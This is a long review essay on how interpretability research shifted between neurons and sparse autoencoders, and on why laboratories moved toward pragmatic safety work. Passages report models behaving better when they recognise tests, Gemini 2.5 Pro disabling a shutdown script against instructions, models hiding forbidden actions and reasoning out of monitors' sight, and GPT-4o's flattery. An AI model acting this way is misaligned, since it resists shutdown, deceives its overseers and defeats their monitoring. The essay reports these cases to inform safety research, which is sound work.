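Here x is the neuron's input, g and u are lists of learned weights, and SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU that turns large negative numbers into almost zero. The first factor acts as a gate. When it is open, the second factor can make the activation strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign is one pole. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

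Counting poles is reasonable for neurons of this type, but it gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could still be unrelated.

Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote that the figure also depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic is weakly active on stories about other voyages and on steam engines. A tool had also listed unrelated jobs for this neuron because it used only the text before each activation, and many of those activations came just before the word "boat". He says he would rather not have given a single score, but early reviewers felt lost without one.

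### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts with one function and develops new ones from those it already has. His example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", a phrase that does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would think it combined two unrelated things.

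Under recursive generalization, each of a neuron's functions is related to another, so knowing one helps a researcher find the rest. Knowing one helps less under superposition, because the combination of functions is close to arbitrary.

The danger is that a long enough chain can connect almost any two concepts. A person or a language model asked to link "tax" with "whale" would probably manage it. To test whether the chains are real, researchers could shuffle jobs between neurons and check how often a rater finds an equally convincing link between unrelated jobs.

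The order in which a neuron's jobs appear during training is better evidence of how they are connected than a plausible explanation. If "diy" always appears after "iy" and before "do it yourself", the chain describes how the neuron developed. Cammarata first described the idea in 2021, before he had watched neurons develop during training. He has since done so and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked, including in the original InceptionV1 architecture.

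### The companion paper

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token.

They considered three ways neurons could have turned out to be bad units. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, they might respond strongly to too many kinds of input, or no description might be precise enough to predict their activity.

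To test how much weak activations matter, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of expert neuron activations and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, its average error in predicting text, rose by 2.9%. Someone explaining a particular prediction can therefore ignore most of the neurons with a modest drop in accuracy. The result does not mean that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons, because the set of strong neurons changes from token to token.

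Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. For example, a neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for "Tornado". Whether that pair is arbitrary depends on if the shared ending counts as a relation. The team accepts that some neurons really are polysemantic.

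Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Three tests used the descriptions:

- **Prediction.** A judge model used the description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation.** The judge estimated the neuron's activity token by token where it was highly active. Switching the neuron off damages the model's predictions, and putting the estimates in its place repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
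- **Text synthesis.** The description was enough for a model to write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text makes the prediction test fairly easy, since a random passage seldom has anything to do with Colorado. Suppose a neuron is highly active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of the passages where the neuron is highly active and 95% of those where it isn't. Only about 2% of the passages the judge picks out would then strongly activate the neuron.

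Text synthesis is harder to pass by luck, but it can miss a neuron's second meaning. Someone who thought the car-and-cat neuron detected only cats could produce a picture of a cat that activated it very strongly. The prediction test catches some of these errors, because a judge expecting only cats would fail to predict the neuron's response to cars. Passing both tests is therefore more convincing than passing either alone.

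The paper also includes baselines made from random directions, which mix many neurons in arbitrary proportions. These matter because automated explanations had scored well even for SAEs trained on randomised networks. If neurons are natural units, a random direction should have more modes than a neuron and be harder to describe. But the 95% and 73% figures are not differences from such a baseline, so they show that people can describe neurons, not that neurons are better units than the alternatives. Showing that would require using the same agents to describe neurons, SAE features and random directions, and the same tests to evaluate the descriptions.

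### Other work on neurons in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, and their collaborators had already compared circuits built from single neurons with circuits built from SAE features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the neuron circuits need no more parts and preserve the model's behaviour equally well. Earlier work had found neurons to be worse, but two changes to the procedure closed the gap. The result doesn't depend on anyone judging whether a neuron has one meaning. It also agrees with results from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where SAE features did no better than the individual entries of an activation.

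*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, then addressed the old objections one at a time. It examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's running calculation. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds "John". The neuron's existing automated description, which is based on when it activates, does not mention the name.

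The researchers found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing across most layers, contrary to the objection that representations change from layer to layer. They confirmed that facts are spread over many neurons, since making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. But those neurons generally represent related concepts, so a person can still make sense of them.

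Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Because neurons need no labels or additional training, even matching trained methods is a good result.

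This research predates Cammarata's essay. Tigges and colleagues cite studies of neurons from 2021 to 2026, so a minority of researchers kept working on neurons while SAEs were popular. In Zollman's models, such persistence lets a community recover a method it gave up too soon.

### Objections and rival results

The essay drew very enthusiastic reactions, and one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. But according to *Media Monitor*, Potts said in October, before the companion paper appeared, that the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. That is a fairer description of the essay than of the later tests. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) presented Neel Nanda as disputing the essay. *Media Monitor* reports that he took a milder view, finding the work interesting but not much of a change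 to the big picture.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. This figure and Cammarata's 90% concern different things, since researchers can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how the neurons together produce an answer.

*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, including Hilton, 2025) sets a demanding standard for such an account, which is that it should tell us more about a network's outputs than we can learn by running the network on random inputs. This matters for rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, 10,000 random trials have only about a 1% chance of including such a case. Neuron descriptions might eventually contribute to a better estimate, but none of the tests in the companion paper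 measures that.

A description that holds for ordinary text may also fail in the cases that matter for safety, because interpretability is supposed to help with behaviour that nobody expects. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes testing the descriptions on unusual material, such as gibberish, jailbreaks, and new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The post also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

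*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the most extensive reply, measured sparsity in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It took the companion paper's 2.9% rise in loss as a limit and measured how many neurons each model had to keep to stay within it. The share of neurons needed fell with size in all four families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger Gemma has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token still rose about twentyfold.

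| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These figures show that explaining one prediction takes more work in a larger model, even if every neuron is easy to interpret. Part of the increase may come from the limit itself, because larger models start with a lower loss and 2.9% of that loss is a smaller absolute amount. The figures do not refute the claim that each neuron has one main function, which the group plans to test separately.

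The group also found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is sparse, but less so than the companion paper's figure of 7.8% suggests. That figure excludes the model's shared expert, which is always active and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With the shared expert counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If one ranks all the neurons together, the model needs 12% to stay within the limit.

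Neurons in mixture-of-experts models can also look selective because each expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router in two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens. The group has not repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the router's choice depends much less on the token itself.

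### Superposition between layers

Clean neurons would not rule out superposition elsewhere in a model. Layers pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers whose values each layer reads and adds to. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about 459,000 neurons write into a list of only 4,096 numbers. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons.

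Linsefors argues in part that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. A rough calculation shows how large the interference could be. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If 200 features are active at strength 1 along such directions, a neuron that reads one of them picks up an error of about √(200/4096), or 0.22. One such error may be tolerable, but if the neurons were in superposition too, they would add errors of their own at every layer. Linsefors thinks correcting these errors would probably not be worth it.

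She also notes that parameter decomposition found fewer active MLP pieces than there are MLP neurons. This is weaker evidence because the decomposed model predicted text clearly worse than the original and the method may have missed some pieces. Her claim applies to well-trained models that use nearly all their capacity, since compression is unnecessary in a network with spare capacity.

A related toy model supports her view of neurons. It seemed to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, which would have been computation in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the model's advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training targets, and the advantage disappears without that mixing.

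When Anthropic's interpretability team published *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson) in August 2026, it still held the older view that neurons are polysemantic. The paper also describes a problem that would remain even with perfect units. Because units communicate through a small residual stream, two unrelated units can appear strongly connected. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the apparent connections between features went unused across millions of tokens. Anyone who wants to read a model's circuits from its weights has to separate these accidental connections from the real ones, whether the units are neurons or dictionary features.

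Linsefors's position would explain how neurons and dictionaries could both be useful. Researchers might study computations through neurons and use dictionaries to read the residual stream between layers. If so, the field would have been wrong to treat the two as rivals, and researchers could return to neurons without abandoning SAEs.

### What caused the reversal

The old and new figures are hard to compare because researchers changed the tools, the models and the criteria at the same time.

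| Work | Model | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Small one-layer model | A person's rating from 0 to 14 | Median of 0 |
| OpenAI study, 2023 | GPT-2 | Neurons whose explanation captures over half of the variation in activity | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job, offshoots allowed | About 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Accuracy at telling activating passages from random text | 95% |
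| Shone and Dunlap, 2026 | Open-weight models | Cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or fewer |

Better tools account for some of the change. Nobody could have seen what the "John" neuron does from its inputs alone, and Arora and colleagues closed the gap with SAEs by changing only the procedure. If tools were the main cause, that would support the exploration view, because researchers would have used what they learned in the SAE years to correct an earlier error. Shone and Dunlap, for example, read the neurons' outputs with the J-lens, which did not exist until July 2026. But researchers would also have rejected the neuron as a unit of analysis because their tools were inadequate, without first testing those tools on neurons whose functions they knew.

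The models also changed, and the best evidence that this mattered comes from InceptionV1. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture and examined it with his current methods, the deep layers were still messy, although he could follow how the least legible neurons had developed. With the newer architecture, almost every neuron in the last layer was clear, so tools alone cannot explain the improvement in that network. The equivalent test for language models would be to run the 2026 tools on GPT-2.

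If architecture is the main cause, both decisions may have been right when researchers made them. The turnover would then reflect changes in the networks as much as flaws in the methods, which fits the exploration view. This dependence on architecture would also limit how far results can accumulate, since the next architecture could make neurons hard to read again.

Looser criteria probably explain much of the difference too. The OpenAI study required an explanation to capture how a neuron's activity varied, while Cammarata allows related offshoots and concentrates on strong activations. There is a reason to concentrate on strong activations, since the companion paper found that removing the weakest ones does only modest damage. But nobody fixed the new standard in advance, and each group of researchers chose a different one. To the extent that the criteria produced the reversal, it supports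 the missing-foundations view, because a field with an agreed test for its units could not reverse its conclusion by changing the test.

Tools and architecture both made a real difference, so the return was more than a change of fashion. But no one has yet scored old and new models with the same tools and standard, so the available evidence does not show exactly how much each cause contributed. Researchers have almost certainly learned less about neurons than the jump from 1.7% to 90% suggests.

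## What literature reviews, position papers and laboratory decisions say

Nobody has yet run the test that would settle how good neurons are as a unit of analysis, but researchers still have to decide what to work on, and many have published their reasons. Their judgement adds to the published record because they know about failed projects that were never published. But they have also built careers on particular methods, and many of them work together, so their agreement may not be independent. How much weight their views deserve therefore depends on how they reached them and what they stood to gain.

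### The case for foundations first

Moshkovitz and colleagues presented the fullest case for foundations at a machine-learning conference in July 2026. They think explainability lacks definitions of what an explanation is for, properties an explanation must have, tests of those properties, and ways for people to act on the result. One of their examples of good practice is the counterfactual explanation, which finds the smallest change to an input that would alter a model's decision. A rejected loan applicant might learn that another $5,000 of income would have been enough. Anyone can check such an explanation, because its goal is exact. It can still be useless, for instance if the applicant would have to be ten years younger, so researchers also have to specify which changes count.

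Moshkovitz and colleagues treat common measures such as sparsity and stability as hypotheses. They say that before relying on a measure, researchers should check that people do a particular task better when explanations score higher on that measure. This amounts to estimating a test's validity before using it to choose methods. They don't want researchers to stop developing methods, and they accept that a project can start from any of the four problems.

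They support this diagnosis with two surveys. For the first, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024.

| What the paper claims to do | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Propose a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| Test whether explanations match the model's behaviour | 56% |
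| Propose a new evaluation measure | 17% |
| Give a formal definition of its goal | 11% |
| Include a study with human users | 11% |

The researchers compared 25 of the model's answers with their own and agreed with 22. If the model mistook a no for a yes 12% of the time, and a yes for a no at the same rate, it would have reported a formal definition in about 12% of papers even if none had one, so the reported 11% may be mostly errors. At the same error rate, the true share of papers proposing new methods would be about 86%, higher than reported, so correcting for these errors would strengthen the conclusion.

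A bigger weakness is that the survey has no comparison group. Machine-learning conferences favour new methods in general, so 77% may be normal for them. The sample is also broader than the paper's target. The language model classified about half the papers as mainly about models designed to be interpretable from the start, which Moshkovitz and colleagues distinguish from the methods they criticise. It classified only about a quarter as mainly about explaining finished models.

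The second survey covered 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Asked why they chose a method, 18 mentioned ease of use or good documentation, 16 popularity, and 10 rigorous research behind it. Fifteen said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation, yet 26 said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, so at least seven people gave both answers. The explanations may have helped them, but it is hard to see how they could tell.

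These results fit the missing-foundations view, though there were only 34 volunteers and most of them used older methods that score the importance of each input. Some of the researchers also already had settled opinions. Cynthia Rudin, one of the ten authors, had argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining opaque models and use interpretable ones instead.

### Whether deep learning had a clearer signal

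Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three objections. One is that existing methods are too flawed to build on, so researchers should discard the bad ones and keep looking. They reply that foundations can be goals and tests for future methods, not only theorems about existing ones. Another objection is that ad hoc methods help users sooner. Moshkovitz and colleagues expect good principles to help more in the long run by preventing wasted work, but they offer no example from explainability.

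The remaining objection, the closest to the exploration view, is that deep learning's methods also came before its theory. They answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, which explainability lacks.

Much of this answer holds up. An image classifier that labels more pictures correctly does its job better, while an SAE that reconstructs activations better may have found almost none of the true features, as Korznikov and colleagues showed with artificial data. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) makes the same contrast. It argues that machine learning moved from toy benchmarks such as handwritten digits to realistic ones, and that interpretability has no agreed standards that would force it to do the same. The two papers have no authors in common, so their agreement is some evidence for the contrast.

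But deep learning's benchmark scores were a less clear signal of progress than the comparison suggests. Lee and colleagues recall natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. On popular datasets, models could often predict the answer after seeing only one of the two statements, which should be impossible if the test measures reasoning about both. Researchers responded with harder examples and filtered datasets. Later work found that models trained on both statements do not necessarily use the shortcut, so it was hard to tell what the original scores meant. The field still made progress because researchers kept finding problems with its benchmarks.

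People may not follow a signal even when it is clear. Potts points out that researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end, and he has seen several other topics move from the margins to the centre of the field.

Interpretability also has clearer signals now than when most of the 617 papers appeared. For example, the comparison of lenses by Petrowitsch and colleagues is a small benchmark that works much as deep learning's benchmarks did. But it compares tools that are easy to swap, so the answer remains stronger for changes of unit than for changes of tool.

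The comparison also supports a narrower remedy than the one in the paper's title, which calls for foundations over ad hoc methods. Deep learning had tests that tracked something people wanted, but it never had an agreed definition of intelligence or even of a good representation. This is a reason to build tests before developing more methods, but it doesn't show that researchers must first agree on what an explanation is.

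### What the reviews found

According to Orgad and colleagues, a 2024 citation study by Marius Mosbach and others found that people cite interpretability papers mainly for their ideas, and that most citations are not for changing how anyone trains, designs or evaluates a model. The study predates most of the laboratory audits that use interpretability, and a citation count leaves out work that companies do not publish. Mosbach also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so the two are not independent judgements.

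Orgad and colleagues call interpretability research actionable if its findings guide decisions whose purpose lies outside interpretability, such as removing a bias or choosing training data. They report that at a 2025 workshop on the subject, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer complain that the work was not actionable enough. Because one complaint was enough for a paper to count, the figure is less damning than it sounds, even though people who submit to such a workshop presumably think their work fits. If every paper had three reviewers who judged independently, each reviewer would need to complain about only 8% of papers to produce that figure.

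Researchers studying small language models discovered induction heads, parts of a network that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Orgad and colleagues say this finding directly influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, because earlier designs of its type lacked this mechanism. Potts credits the same finding with improving two other designs. The finding came from research aimed at understanding and has outlasted several changes of method, as the view that turnover is healthy exploration would predict.

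A large group of specialists signed the review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues, which lists defects in SAEs. Several of them were from Anthropic, whose own SAEs had some of those defects. Criticism of one's own work is usually more believable than criticism of a rival's, and this list contained both, since some of the other signatories were developing parameter decomposition, a rival method. Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy, Bilal Chughtai and Jack Lindsey also signed the review and later announced the changes of direction at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so the review and those announcements are partly the same people's opinion. A journal published the review in September 2025, after opinion had already turned against SAEs.

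Lee and colleagues scored four families of methods against three scientific standards. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism across runs and after small changes. It is predictive if researchers can use it to forecast how the model will behave on untested inputs.

| Family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
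|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models must base their predictions on concepts that experts have labelled. In one study of knee X-rays, predictions improved markedly after doctors corrected the concepts. "Attention" here means reading an explanation from the weights a model gives to each word. No family of methods meets all three standards.

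Lee and colleagues do not explain how they assigned the scores, and some are debatable. The "no" for SAEs fits the instability that Paulo and Belrose found across random seeds, but it fits less well with the features that Peng and colleagues found in dictionaries of different sizes. The "yes" for probing seems generous, because Lee and colleagues say a reproducible interpretation should hold for unfamiliar inputs, and the truth probes of Poulis and colleagues failed on negated sentences.

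If the scores are roughly right, probing does at least as well as SAEs on every standard, although it became popular years earlier. That counts against the idea that turnover has selected for better science. But the table has only four rows and omits transcoders, attribution graphs, parameter decomposition and natural language autoencoders, so it provides little evidence about turnover since 2024.

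### Potts's case for a creative, chaotic field

Potts wrote his 2025 essay as a discussion paper for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised on the next five years of interpretability. He reached his conclusions by answering the sceptical remarks he often hears, one at a time, and drawing on his memory of how other fields developed.

He disagrees that neural networks are too complex to understand, arguing that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists study something harder without being discouraged. He compares the view that engineering needs no theory to epidemiologists saying they don't need genetics. He accepts that a particular theory may deserve doubt while it is new, but he expects deep causal theories to produce new techniques in the long run.

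Potts is less consistent about practical results. He argues that interpretability has already improved AI, partly by counting informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability research, but he uses a stricter standard for safety. His example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely flattering in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. Potts counts the episode as a missed opportunity for interpretability because, as far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or a set of activations, although the informal analysis would make it a success by his broader definition.

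The stricter standard is more useful here because the dispute is about methods that look inside a model. Potts applies it when he says that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for when such tests start to fail.

He concludes that the field should keep its mixture of careful theory and wild experiments while adding deeper theory, richer studies of things people care about, more practical successes, and goals other than safety. This advice is about the future and doesn't show that chaos has led the field to select good methods so far. The call for more theory also comes from someone whose own group works on causal theories of interpretation. His 2026 account of the SAE years describes nearly everyone crowding into one method, which fits poorly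 with his approval of how the field had been working.

### Google DeepMind's change of goal

Laboratories show their judgement in how they use their researchers' time, which is a bigger commitment than signing a position paper. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues announced that their team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team would instead work on problems directly relevant to the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and would measure its progress on specific tasks.

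Part of their reason was disappointment that complete understanding still seemed far away, despite real but partial successes such as finding signs of planning inside models. SAEs left errors that showed no sign of disappearing. When researchers disabled one part of a network, other parts often compensated, which made the results harder to interpret. Models had also begun to act over many steps and use tools, which most existing techniques could not handle. They also saw new opportunities. Newer models showed worrying behaviour that earlier ones did not, so there was more to study, and researchers had become better at planting such behaviour deliberately.

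The team starts with a distant goal, such as making future models behave the same whether or not someone is testing them. Researchers cannot study future models, so they choose a proxy task, a measurable problem in a current model that resembles the future one. For example, they might take a model that behaves better when it recognises a test and try to suppress that recognition. The team considers a proxy task good enough if success would make the researchers believe they had moved closer to the goal.

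Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. The company's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become good at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in them. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction linked to this recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better. Editing activations can have side effects, so researchers have to check that they have changed the model's awareness of the test and not simply made it behave worse.

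Google DeepMind also advises researchers to begin with the simplest method that might work and to build something new only when it fails. In its example, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems after being told that it would soon shut down. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, without examining its activations, and found that it was confused about which of two instructions mattered more. After they added a sentence giving shutdown priority, the model always complied.

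The team's account of its SAE research is the most direct first-hand testimony for the missing-foundations view. For much of 2024, the team judged SAEs by how well they traded off sparsity against reconstruction error. It improved these measures without knowing how small the error had to be or what anyone could do with an SAE that had less error. The team says it learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could describe any activation in interpretable terms. It learned much more from practical tasks, including the harm detectors described earlier. It still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

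This judgement is believable because it counts against the group's own earlier work, but it is still one group's view. Wiblin, introducing a long interview with Nanda, repeats the same person's judgement when he reports Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is "probably dead".

Google DeepMind's example supports exploration more than its procedure suggests. By its account, the Sonnet 4.5 work by Lindsey's team began with a question rather than a proxy task. Somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards treating the interaction as real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but is wary of letting them direct the research. Google DeepMind lets researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, which they may extend once. They then have to find a task that confirms the insight.

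Proxy tasks can go wrong in the same way as the reconstruction scores they replaced. Google DeepMind itself gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It would pass a test made of such cases but miss a model that lies more carefully. *balancing rigor and utility*, a review that otherwise supports the change, says the main risk is that the harder researchers optimise for a proxy, the more likely it is to drift from the real goal. Google DeepMind's answer is to keep comparing the task with the goal and to replace the task when they diverge, which works only if somebody notices the divergence.

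### Anthropic's shift in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team was long the best-known advocate of fully understanding models. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved substantially over the past year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not write down and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic science at several levels of abstraction.

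Lindsey first gives reasons why such work is needed. Companies monitor their models partly by reading their written reasoning, but this may stop working as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was representing when it did so.

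Unlike Google DeepMind's reasons for changing course, these do not imply that the older research was failing. Lindsey's argument that interpretability has become urgent is about the models, and the same team might have kept its older programme if the models had been safer.

It is also an argument that Lindsey's own team has become more necessary to its employer, which is a reason for some caution. Google DeepMind's researchers are in a similar position, since both teams study models their employers sell. A team that has to show results within months will probably prefer goals it can reach in that time, whatever the state of the science.

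### Whether baselines select for understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay posted on a personal blog and a discussion forum, makes the main objection to Google DeepMind's approach. It argues that researchers who study a model's internals must compete with people who only write prompts or train on more data, even though studying internals takes more effort. The projects that survive are those that beat a simple baseline, and these may not be the ones that taught anybody how the model works. The essay compares this to keeping two scoreboards, one for understanding and one for changing behaviour, and predicts that researchers will end up reading only the second.

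The mechanism is plausible because it is another case of the test validity problem. For example, prompting scored highest on the steering test in AxBench, although it reveals nothing about the model's internals.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* uses natural language autoencoders as its main example. It quotes their developers' warning that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given piece of text, and that the text may describe something the activation does not contain. The essay concludes that these tools may fail both as science and as safety monitors. The scientific criticism is fair if understanding means tracing a mechanism, but the criticism of safety monitoring goes too far, because the tools have already helped auditors find the cause of a planted misbehaviour.

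Google DeepMind's best answer is that a task can directly test whether researchers understand why a model acts as it does. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked other researchers to identify it. Nobody can do this well by steering the model's behaviour in a useful direction. Another such task is to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving, and then try it.

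They do not require that account to describe the network's internal steps. In the shutdown experiment, the researchers explained Gemini's behaviour well enough to change it but learned nothing more about its circuits. Whether this is a loss depends on what people will need later. If models stop writing down their reasoning, as Lindsey fears, the simple methods that work best today may be the first to fail, and nobody will have developed alternatives. Google DeepMind argues that researchers can wait and study such cases when they arise. Waiting is reasonable if a new method takes months to develop, but risky if it takes ten years.

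The essay does not list projects that laboratories dropped for failing to beat a baseline, so the size of the effect is unknown. It also seems too strict in requiring researchers to choose between understanding and results. For instance, the study of rhyme planning used an intervention to test a claim about what a model represents, and a practical audit can lead to a discovery about the model.

### What a change of goal says about turnover

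Method turnover is harder to interpret when laboratories also change their goals. A laboratory may drop SAEs because they failed at the task it built them for, which is evidence against the method. But it may also drop them because it now wants a monitor that works next year, in which case it could abandon even a method that was improving steadily. The two laboratories' decisions involved both kinds of reason, in different proportions.

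Google DeepMind's decision gives some support to each view. Its researchers say they could not tell from their old measure whether they were making progress, which is almost exactly what the missing-foundations view claims. They then looked for better measures and changed what they worked on in response, as the exploration view expects of a healthy field. The team's negative results came about a year and a half after the first SAE results on language models, which is a long time for a capable and well-funded group to rely on a poor measure.

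They say they would want quick feedback even if artificial general intelligence were 20 years away, because they think long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps that researchers can check. So their decision is partly a judgement about how science works, and expecting more time is not enough reason to dismiss it. Others read the history of science differently. Orgad and colleagues cite David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research because nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. They agree with him that not all work has to be practical immediately.

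Anthropic's decision is weaker evidence for either view, because a growing need for safety work would draw people away from long-term research whether or not that research had good foundations. The timing may still matter, because two of the most prominent teams have now moved in the same direction within about a year, and in Zollman's models a community that moves together can abandon a good method on little evidence. For now, the field is still varied. Barez and colleagues' November 2026 survey distinguishes six research orientations, including the pragmatic one, the ambitious one, and others that focus on how models learn or on training models to interpret themselves. Goodfire is still breaking networks down into neurons and pieces of weights.

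The new goals could make later turnover in methods easier to judge if laboratories keep some tasks fixed. For example, Anthropic could try each new method on the Sonnet 4.5 problem and publish the scores beside those of the original steering direction. If each team instead chooses a new proxy task for every project, as Google DeepMind's advice allows, researchers will know that a method worked on the task its inventors chose but will have trouble comparing it with the previous method.

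## What audits of other fast-changing fields found

By 2019, it was hard to compare results in research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or articles to users. Papers on the newest methods used more than 20 public datasets, most of which appeared in only one or two papers. Other researchers eventually re-ran the methods themselves. Researchers in several other fields have run similar audits, and the designs of those audits are useful for finding out whether new interpretability methods are better than old ones.

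The cases below are well known, which makes them a biased sample. Audits that find steady progress attract less attention, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often fast-changing fields overestimate their progress.

### Neural recommendation methods

Deep learning came to dominate recommendation research within a few years, and many papers reported beating the previous best method. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, searched four leading conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 relevant papers. They could reproduce only seven with the original code and data. For each of those seven, they kept the paper's datasets, measures and reported settings, and added simple competitors, such as recommending items similar to the ones a user already likes or recommending the most popular items to everybody. They ran 35 tuning trials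 per dataset for each simple method with adjustable settings.

The simple methods often beat six of the seven neural ones. The seventh beat the simple methods by 10% to 20%, but did not consistently beat a linear model from 2011.

The audit also shows that neural methods can improve and still perform worse than a non-neural one. On one dataset of research articles, a neural method from 2015 placed 5.4% of the articles a user wanted among its top 50 suggestions, and its 2018 successor placed 7.7% there. A tuned non-neural method based on similar items placed over 18%. A comparison of only the two neural methods would have shown real progress. Many researchers made comparisons of this kind because earlier neural methods had become the standard baselines, even though they had never been strong ones.

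Other gains came from mistakes. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tested one film recommendation method on the training and test split its developers had published, and it found 50% more of the relevant films than the best simple competitor. But that split did not look random, although the developers' paper said it was. With random splits, the method did about as well as recommending the most popular films to everyone.

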